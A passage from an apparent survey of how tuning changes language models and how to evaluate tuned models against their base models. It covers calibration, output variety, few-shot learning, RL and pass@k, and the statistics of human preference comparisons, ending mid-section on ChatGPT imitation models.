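Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 55%, and 20 of them (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

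A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. The model in this example is right 65% of the time, so its ECE would be zero if it reported 65% confidence in every answer. Evaluators should therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a measure such as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that is equally confident in everything.

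OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. Tuning made calibration significantly worse, although it left the model's average score on multiple-choice exams unchanged.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found the same pattern when models wrote short factual answers in their own words. On TriviaQA, the tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 were all more overconfident than their base models. Tan and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

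They then used the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. The tuned model writes an answer, and the base model receives the question and that answer and computes the probability of each token. The average of these probabilities replaces the tuned model's confidence. The comparison is well controlled because the answers and their accuracy stay the same and only the source of the confidence changes. The table gives the ECE for the tuned models' answers with each source of confidence.

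| Tuned model | Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned model | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tuned model | 0.341 | 0.556 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base model | 0.112 | 0.316 | 0.039 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Tuned model | 0.212 | 0.440 | 0.247 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Base model | 0.027 | 0.230 | 0.047 |

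The base model's confidence is better in every row, and it more than halves the error on average over five datasets. But its ECE is still 0.25 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. That is poor, so base models are not always well calibrated. The results were better for larger models. On TriviaQA, using the base model's confidence instead of its own reduced the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's ECE from 0.209 to 0.044.

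Running a second model for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. The map needs no labelled answers and did nearly as well, with an average ECE of 0.186 against 0.164 for the full base model. This suggests that tuning leaves much of the information about confidence inside the model but changes how the output reflects it. Laubrock's classifiers gave a similar result for judgements of truth. Both of Tan and colleagues' methods require access to the base model.

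It is less clear which stage of tuning harms calibration. For Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 in the final model, so most of the error was present before preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning was trained further in three ways on the same data. SFT gave good calibration, with an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 over seven benchmarks. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the model right more often.

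The two results can both be true, because the training data differed. The SFT data in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same seven benchmark tasks and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, while Olmo 2's SFT was meant to produce a general assistant. SFT aimed at particular tasks can apparently repair calibration on them, but this is weak evidence about how ordinary SFT affects calibration.

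*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that tuning keeps damaging calibration because developers optimise for what they measure, and few measure calibration. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". The paper also cites a finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Evaluators should therefore keep the layout of the conversation fixed when comparing confidence. They should also state whether each figure comes from token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

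### Variety

A model that writes one good poem about autumn may write nearly the same one for every user. Evaluators measure this by sampling many answers to the same request and computing how much they differ, for example from the share of word sequences that occur only once or from how similar the answers are in meaning. They can also compare answers to different requests, because a model may reuse the same openings and structure across them.

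*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their answers varied much less on several measures. Because the comparison was with SFT models rather than the base model, it isolates the effect of RLHF but does not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

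*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared tuned and base models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage: picking random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing creatively. The base models did better on all of them. When asked for a random number, the tuned models favoured 7, and in some game positions they became almost completely predictable. Their creative writing was more pleasant but less original. Models with higher scores on common benchmarks also tended to do worse on these tasks.

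The random-number task is easy to reproduce because the ideal answer is known. A perfectly random choice from 1 to 10 has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A model that picked 7 half the time and spread the other half evenly over the remaining numbers would have 2.58 bits. Predictability also makes a model easier to beat in games. If it plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%.

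Creative writing is harder to score. Tuned models were found to write more pleasantly but less originally, and a preference study could miss the loss of originality because raters who see one poem from each model may well choose the more pleasant one. But variety is not valuable in itself, and random words would score very well on most measures of it, so an evaluator should count only answers that meet some minimum standard. The evaluator should also sample from both models at several temperatures, because a higher temperature can make a tuned model's answers more varied and a comparison at a single setting may exaggerate the loss.

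### Learning from examples in the prompt

Tuning might also weaken a model's ability to learn from solved examples. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, studied this by mixing the weights of the two models in a pair. If W_B are the base model's weights and W_T the tuned model's, the mixed model has the weights

W_B + λ(W_T − W_B).

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. The researchers tried nine evenly spaced values for each of 18 pairs. This needs no training, but the mixed models never existed as checkpoints during tuning.

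They tested each mixture with solved examples on 21 datasets for tasks such as classification, finding names in a text and answering questions about a passage. They also measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, between the tuned model and the mixture that did best on the 21 datasets.

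| Pair | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 | −6.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 0.75 | −4.4 |

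The fully tuned model did not have the best few-shot score in any of the 18 pairs. In 17 pairs, a mixture of the base and tuned models beat both, and in the other, Mixtral 8x22B, the base model scored best. The mixture's largest gain over the better of the two was 2.5 points, for Llama-3 8B.

The unmixed models were more evenly split, with the base model scoring higher in nine pairs and the tuned model in the other nine. Every Llama 2 and Llama 3 base model in the study beat its tuned version, but from Llama 3.1 onwards the tuned versions scored higher. Tuning therefore does not always damage few-shot performance, and newer tuning methods may avoid most of the harm.

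İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ using the same scores they report. The highest of nine noisy scores will usually be a little too high, so gains of less than a point, such as OLMo 2 13B's, deserve little weight. But chance is unlikely to explain why the peak fell between the two parents in 17 of 18 pairs. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models wordier, which makes it harder for a program to extract a short answer. If so, part of the gain comes from the form of the answers and would disappear with a grader that was less strict about form.

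Developers may be able to improve few-shot performance without giving up much instruction following. With λ at 0.625, Llama-2 70B's few-shot score was 5.9% above the fully tuned model's, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell by at most 1% in relative terms. The best mixture for few-shot tasks had lowered the win rate by 16.6 percentage points.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

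The most disputed drawback of tuning concerns reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models much better at mathematics on the first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets models solve problems their base models could not. The paper was a runner-up for a best-paper award at NeurIPS and started a long argument over what pass@k measures.

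One study compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. Both models in each pair had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. This avoids the unequal sampling that weakens Munjal and colleagues' 2026 results. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

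For example, a base model might solve problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training might then raise A to 90% but lower B to zero.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Most users would prefer the trained model because they ask once and want a right answer, but it can no longer solve one of the problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more reliably without adding new ones, and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They also found that the base models gave high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did appear to add new reasoning.

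The trained models' lead at one attempt (pass@1) may be overstated. The researchers gave the base models no solved examples, to avoid teaching them anything in the prompt, and note that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Part of the lead therefore probably comes from the trained models having learned to answer in the required format.

Guessing is a more serious problem when models get many attempts. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 12% of the problems in 128 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On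 AIME, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

These checks show that the base models did not solve the hard problems by luck alone. But the checks cover few problems, and the two models did about equally well on them, so they do not confirm that the base model can solve a wider range of problems. The code and image results also do not involve a true base model, because the models tested had already been through instruction tuning or distillation before reinforcement learning.

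In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts, *k*. They used a language model to check the reasoning because there were too many attempts to read by hand. Checking the reasoning removes many lucky guesses but introduces another error that grows with *k*. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of faulty arguments, and a model reaches the right answer by faulty arguments 50 times, the checker has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of them.

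*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) objects instead that earlier studies stopped training too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model beat its starting point at many values of *k*, including on some problems that the starting model never solved. This is good evidence against the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about training that begins from a pure base model. Also, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 1%.

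Ordinary pass@k can show that a model is able to produce a right answer, but when *k* is large and there are few possible answers, it cannot separate reasoning from lucky guesses. Requiring correct reasoning addresses lucky guesses but makes the result depend on the checker. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the training methods they tested mostly made models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce. Their stronger claim, that the base model sets an upper limit, does not hold for reinforcement learning in general if *ProRL*'s results are right.

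An evaluator who wants to test this on a newer pair of models should prefer tasks where a guess is very unlikely to succeed, such as writing programs that must pass many tests, and report the whole curve from one attempt to several hundred. It also helps to rerun the problems that only one of the models solved, using fresh samples, because the result may easily reverse if the base model solved a problem once in 256 attempts and the trained model never did.

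## Running a human preference comparison

Requests for stories or advice have no single correct answer, so evaluators usually ask people to judge which of two models handles them better. Many of the possible problems with such a study arise before rating begins, when the evaluator chooses the prompts, raters and rules.

### Choosing the prompts

The evaluator should sample prompts from the use being studied. Logs of real requests work best, after removing near-duplicates and capping the number from any one user, as in the InstructGPT study. Without logs, raters can write the prompts themselves, although they may not ask what real users would. Public prompt collections are free and let others repeat the study, but developers may have tuned a model on them.

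The mix of requests also affects the result. If the tuned model wins 90% of comparisons on requests for advice and 60% on rewriting tasks, its overall win rate is 75% when the two are equally common and 84% when four requests in five are for advice. It is therefore best to match the mix of requests found in real use and to report a win rate for each type as well.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences between models easier to detect. Easier detection is not a good enough reason to give up realistic prompts, and the evidence for it is weak. Lee compares MT-Bench, which has fixed prompts, with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. In the median pair of models, the winner took about 82% of decisive votes on Chatbot Arena and 79% on MT-Bench, so the margins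 were slightly smaller on the curated set, though the pairs of models differed. Lee also reports that preferences varied 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. But hardly any prompt on Chatbot Arena received a second vote, which makes it impossible to separate differences between prompts from differences between voters.

### Pairwise choices or separate ratings

Raters can choose between two answers (a pairwise study) or score one answer at a time (a rating study).

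*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) argues for ratings over pairwise votes because a win does not show how good either answer was. Both could be nearly perfect or full of invented facts. A single vote also combines qualities that conflict. If someone asks how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one model might suggest two methods in two sentences and another might list seven, and the better answer depends on whether the rater values brevity or completeness.

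In one study, crowdworkers scored four tuned models' answers to prompts from seven collections. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, twice on each of two platforms. Two language models scored the same answers. GPT-4 had the highest score most often, but Anthropic's Claude v1.3 came first for understandability and harmlessness, usually by a small margin. The models scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness. A pairwise study would have missed this because comparing models with each other cannot reveal a weakness they all share.

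Ratings have their own problems. Many models scored close to 5 for understandability, which left little room to tell them apart. Correlations between the four sources of scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 with all criteria combined, and were lowest for conciseness and understandability. People also use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed more closely when they compared pairs. A severe rater who sees more of one model's answers lowers that model's average, so in a rating study each rater should score both models on the same prompts.

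Pairwise comparisons are faster than filling out a rubric, a detailed scoring form. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric took 4.73 minutes. The comparisons also recovered the known order of quality better.

The two methods can favour different answers to the same prompt. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes such cases, including one where people who compared the answers directly found one dull compared with the other, which was denser.

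Pairwise choice is the better main measure for a matched pair of models, because the study has one difference to detect and usually a small budget. A few yes/no labels on each answer, like those in the InstructGPT study, can show why raters preferred one answer and whether both models have the same fault.

### Single answers or live conversations

Most studies show raters finished answers to fixed prompts. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold conversations instead. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, received two replies and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. To compare two models, the researchers had each model write one reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. This protocol tests how models handle follow-up questions, and the rater doesn't have to guess what the user meant because the rater is the user.

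Having both models continue from the reply the worker preferred at each turn has a serious drawback for base models. If the tuned model wrote most of the preferred replies, the transcript works as a few-shot prompt for the base model, whose later replies will probably be better than any it would have produced alone. An evaluator can report the first turn separately, or give each model its own conversation and ask the worker for a verdict at the end. Separate conversations are closer to real use, but they soon diverge, which adds noise to the comparison.

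Fixed prompts avoid these problems, and other people can judge the saved answers again. Fixed prompts are the safer default unless the study is about follow-up questions.

### Crowdworkers or experts

Bai and colleagues recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and through Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. On Mechanical Turk, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers who wrote sophisticated and varied messages because they expected good writers to also be good judges. They did not screen workers for agreement with their own judgments, and in a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

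Zhang and colleagues tested Mechanical Turk candidates by asking them to score 17 answers that the researchers had already scored. They kept the 16 of 19 workers who got more than 85% right, but counted any score within one point of the researchers' score as right, so someone who always answered 4 would have been marked right on every item the researchers had scored 3, 4 or 5. The other platform, Scale, also hid test items in the ordinary work, which helps catch people who stop paying attention.

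Screening raters by agreement makes their judgements more consistent, but it also selects people who share the researchers' taste. Screening may not help much. In the InstructGPT study, raters who had skipped the screening test agreed with one another slightly more often than those who had passed it.

Knowledge of the subject matters more. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers found strong signs that the helper understood the other person's feelings in 50% of one set of support conversations, while experts found them in 20%. Crowdworkers also rarely check facts. Those who worked for Bai and colleagues often preferred replies with broken web links.

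An expensive example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' work with that of human professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The graders came from the relevant occupation and took over an hour per comparison on average. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three people graded each output, so one model needed 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time at that rate. The expense is justified when only a professional would notice a serious error. People who resemble the intended users are the right judges of a poem or a list of holiday ideas.

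A preference study that covers several fields can send each prompt to someone who knows the field. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys, recruited 30 experts with PhD-level knowledge and had them judge only surveys from their own discipline. It had only one expert each for physics and psychology, so the human judgements in each of those fields are one person's opinion.

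### Instructions, names and order

The instructions have to define "better". They should state which quality comes first when helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict, whether raters should look facts up, and how to judge a good answer that runs on into unrelated text. Bai and colleagues left most of this to their workers' intuition, apart from telling them that lying isn't helpful. With loose instructions, judgements reflect raters' different tastes. Detailed instructions make a study easier to repeat, but they can determine which model wins, as with the InstructGPT study's request about stealing from a grocery store. A trial with 30 to 50 prompts will reveal most of the unclear rules. The evaluator should then rewrite the instructions and discard the trial judgements.

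A program should remove model names from the answers and any files, display both answers in the same layout, and choose at random which one appears on the left. Each rater should also see the prompts in a different order, because people's standards may shift as they get used to good answers.

Raters may still recognise a model by its style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers left these habits in to avoid altering the work being judged. Run-on text can make a base model even easier to spot. A simple check is to ask raters at the end which answers they think came from the base model, and to report how often they were right.

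### Ties and skipped prompts

Suppose raters make 100 comparisons, preferring the tuned model in 60 and the base model in 10, and calling the other 30 ties. Four common scoring rules give four different results.

| Rule for ties | Tuned model's result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 86% |
| Count each as half a win | 75% |
| Count wins only | 60% |
| Count wins and ties together | 90% |

Lee leaves ties out. Patwardhan and colleagues count ties with wins in their best-known figure, that Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat the professionals on 47.6% of deliverables. Bai and colleagues asked how strong each preference was and dropped the weakest ones from their datasets, which is sensible for training data but would exaggerate a win rate. An evaluator can also force a choice, but raters then choose between near-equal responses more or less at random, which pulls the result towards 50%.

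Counting each tie as half a win is a good rule for the main win rate because it uses every comparison. The evaluator should also publish the number of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply another rule.

A tie does not always mean that the two responses are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that 30 to 40% of votes in three public datasets were ties, and that rating systems predicted votes slightly better when they ignored the ties. Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons make ties more informative, particularly when a base model may fail outright.

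Raters should be able to skip a prompt that they do not understand or cannot judge, and another rater can then take it. They should decide whether to skip before they see the answers. Otherwise they may skip the pairs that are hardest to check, and those may involve one model more than the other.

### Repeated judgements and the analysis plan

With a fixed budget, judging many prompts once each gives a more precise win rate than judging fewer prompts several times. But the evaluator can't measure agreement between judges without some repeats, so having three to five people judge 100 or 200 of the prompts is a reasonable compromise. More repeats make sense when prompts are expensive, as in GDPval, where professionals built each task from their own work.

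An evaluator can also sample several answers per prompt from each model. This reduces the noise that a model's varying answers add to the average score, but not the noise from the choice of prompts, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong questions, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

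Before collecting any judgements, the evaluator should write down the main comparison, the rule for ties, the number of comparisons, the grounds for excluding raters, and the method for calculating errors. Someone who chose the rule for ties afterwards could report anything from 60% to 90% in the example above. Fixing the number of comparisons in advance also matters, because a study that stops as soon as the difference looks significant will too often stop on a difference caused by chance.

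The plan should list every comparison the evaluator intends to test. The InstructGPT study had 105 possible pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, about five of them would look significantly different even if all the set-ups were equally good. The simplest correction, which is rather strict, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for such calculations. In its reanalysis of a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant after correction.

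### How many comparisons are enough

If a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the 95% interval around its win rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

The interval of ±3 points around InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 implies about 540 independent comparisons. Halving the interval would take four times as many comparisons.

Planning a study requires a slightly different calculation, because the evaluator wants a good chance of detecting a real difference. That chance is the study's power. With a 5% threshold, Lee gives the number of decisive comparisons needed as

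n ≈ (1.96 + z)² / (4δ²),

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, and *z* is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 65% | 90 | 120 |
| 70% | 50 | 65 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models as judges of medical answers, gives a similar figure, about 114 for a 65% win rate at 90% power.

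Comparing a tuned model with a base model on bare requests takes few comparisons, because the difference is usually large. Comparing it with a well-prompted base model takes far more. 780 comparisons would take about 25 hours at *JudgmentBench*'s median of about two minutes each, or 780 hours at an hour each, as in GDPval. The formula counts only decisive judgements, so if 30 to 40% are ties, 780 decisive judgements require about 1,100 to 1,300 comparisons.

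Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate the win rate. In one example, a pilot of 50 judgements gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 730. But the interval around that result runs from 42% to 70%, so the estimate is a poor basis for planning. It is better to decide what difference would matter in practice and use the pilot to test the instructions.

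More importantly, Lee points out that failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equal. When people compared URIAL's answers with the tuned Mistral model's on 100 requests, they judged 71% to be ties. URIAL won roughly 19 of the remaining 29 or so. The confidence interval for URIAL's win rate among these runs from about 48% to 83%, which is compatible with both equality and a large lead for the base model. To support a claim of equality, the evaluator should choose a range in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and show that the whole interval falls inside it.

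### Several judgements on one prompt

These formulas assume that the comparisons are independent. Votes from three people who judge the same two answers are not. If the tuned model happened to write a poor answer to that prompt, all three will probably vote against it.

Suppose three raters judge each of 100 prompts. All three prefer the tuned model on 50 prompts, two do on 20, one does on 10, and none does on 20. The tuned model wins 200 of the 300 judgements, or 67%. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of ±5.3 points.

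Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. If s_ic is 1 when judgement *i* on prompt *c* favours the tuned model and 0 when it does not, and s̄ is the overall win rate, then

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ).

The inner sum adds up one prompt's deviations from the overall average. In the example, the tuned model averages two votes per prompt, so the inner sums are 1, 0, −1 and −2 for the four groups of prompts. Their squares add up to 50 × 1 + 20 × 0 + 10 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 140, so the standard error is √140 / 300, or 3.9 points. The interval widens to ±7.7 points, which means the 300 judgements give about as much precision as 143 independent ones.

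The correction for clustering can be larger. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had 47 people rate ten models on 62 questions, collecting 29,140 ratings, but it counts only 62 observations per model when comparing models, one for each question. Lee found that clustering had almost no effect on Chatbot Arena, but only because few prompts there had more than one vote.

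All the comparisons in a live conversation form one cluster. Each rater's comparisons also form a cluster, because raters have lasting preferences. With only a handful of raters, no formula works well, and the evaluator should report each rater's win rate separately.

A rating study should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and compute the standard error from those differences. This removes much of the noise from prompts that are hard for both models. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, which does not follow from the formula beside it.

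### From wins to scores

A study with several models produces a win rate for each pair, and the Bradley–Terry model turns these into one score per model. It applies the reward model's formula to whole models, so the chance *p* that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the gap between their scores. Solving the formula for that gap gives

s_i − s_j = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With two models, the scores give the same information as the win rate. With more, a program searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable. With those scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 70 of 100, and A beats C in 80 of 100. The best-fitting gaps are 0.76 from A to B and 0.76 from B to C, which predict win rates of 68%, 68% and 82%. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding the same number to every score doesn't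 change the predicted win rates.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the voting site, uses this method for its ranking. Many rankings use the Elo scale from chess, where

gap = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

One unit on the Bradley–Terry scale is about 174 Elo points. An 85% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 300 points, and 71% to about 155. With InstructGPT's 85 ± 3%, the gap is between about 263 and 346 points. If one model wins every comparison, the formula gives an infinite gap. This can happen in a small study with an unprompted base model.

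The basic model does not account for ties. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains, evaluators can count a tie as half a win or use one of two older extensions that estimate the chance of a tie. In both extensions, ties become more likely as the scores get closer.

The scoring model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the wins are equally strong, it gives all three the same score, even though no pair is evenly matched. Evaluators should therefore publish the win rate for each pair alongside the scores.

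The number of judgements needed for a stable ranking depends partly on how "stable" is defined. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, required a rank correlation of 0.95 with the final ranking. Reaching this took about 200 raters with five systems, but only about 100 with seven. A likely reason is that swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a list of five but only to 0.96 in a list of seven, so the shorter list had to be in exactly the right order.

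### What a win rate leaves out

A vote counts the same whether the better answer was slightly better or much better. In each case below, the tuned model wins 85 of 100 comparisons. The numbers shown are differences in quality on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Case | On the 85 wins | On the 15 losses | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually a little better | +1 | −1 | +0.70 |
| Usually much better | +4 | −1 | +3.25 |
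| Usually a little better, sometimes terrible | +1 | −6 | −0.05 |

In the third case, the tuned model wins 85% of the votes but is slightly worse on average. The 300-point Elo gap doesn't measure the size of the difference either, because it is calculated from the same votes. To measure that, the evaluator has to collect ratings or ask how strong each preference is.

Win rates against different opponents are not comparable. Hewitt and colleagues reported a 24.4% win rate for a base model with three handwritten rules against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues reported 8.2% for another base model with URIAL's prompt against a version of GPT-4. These figures are not evidence that the rules work better than the prompt. Similarly, if two developers each report that their tuned model beats its own base model 85% of the time, the one that started from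 the weaker base model may still have the weaker assistant.

The raters and settings also have to match. Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo gaps between some of their models than an earlier Anthropic study of similar models did. They attribute this mainly to a change in sampling settings, and suggest that crowdworkers may also have come to expect more after using better models.

### What agreement between raters means

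The contractors in the InstructGPT study agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that most people would prefer one of the two answers, and that each rater independently matches this majority with probability *q*. Two raters agree if both match it or both miss it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for *q* gives

q = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2,

which is about 84% when agreement is 73%. On this account, the raters are fairly reliable, and a vote among three of them would find the majority's choice 93% of the time.

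But the calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on the winner in 46% of pairs, and the other 54% are so close that raters effectively choose at random. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but extra votes would be useless because raters already agree on the obvious pairs and have no majority preference on the close ones.

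An evaluator can tell these situations apart by having five people judge the same pairs.

| Vote | All pairs equally hard | Obvious and close pairs mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 42% | 49% |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 to 2 | 18% | 34% |

Real data will probably fall between the two columns. Many 3-to-2 votes suggest that the models are often equally good or that raters want different things, and training raters better won't change either.

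Agreement between raters also depends on how one-sided the comparison is. If two raters independently had an 85% chance of choosing the tuned model on every prompt, regardless of the answers, they would still agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the win rate for the same comparisons.

Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. The 71% agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues report among their experts is not directly comparable to the contractors' 73%, because they give half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Under that rule, two people choosing at random among win, loss and tie would score 56%, compared with 50% when there are only two options.

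Low agreement can come from real differences in what raters want, as well as from carelessness. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to study, and cites earlier findings that majority votes can erase real differences between people. If half the raters want a short answer about gym shoes and half want a full list, the overall win rate is 50%, and win rates for each rater would show the two clear and opposite preferences behind it.

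## Where human preference judgements mislead

Raters who agree with one another can still be wrong about which answer is better. A larger study does not correct this, because it only measures the raters' preferences more precisely. Tuning can make answers more appealing without making them more accurate, and a tuned model's win rate against its base model can rise with either appeal or accuracy.

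### Models that imitate ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. Vicuna's developers claimed their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach by training imitation models from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The broad training set, of up to 150 million tokens, came mostly from ChatGPT conversations people posted online.

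Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers compared imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Counting ties with wins favors the imitation models, but the quality of their answers surprised the researchers.

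Benchmarks gave a much less flattering result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | Base | Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

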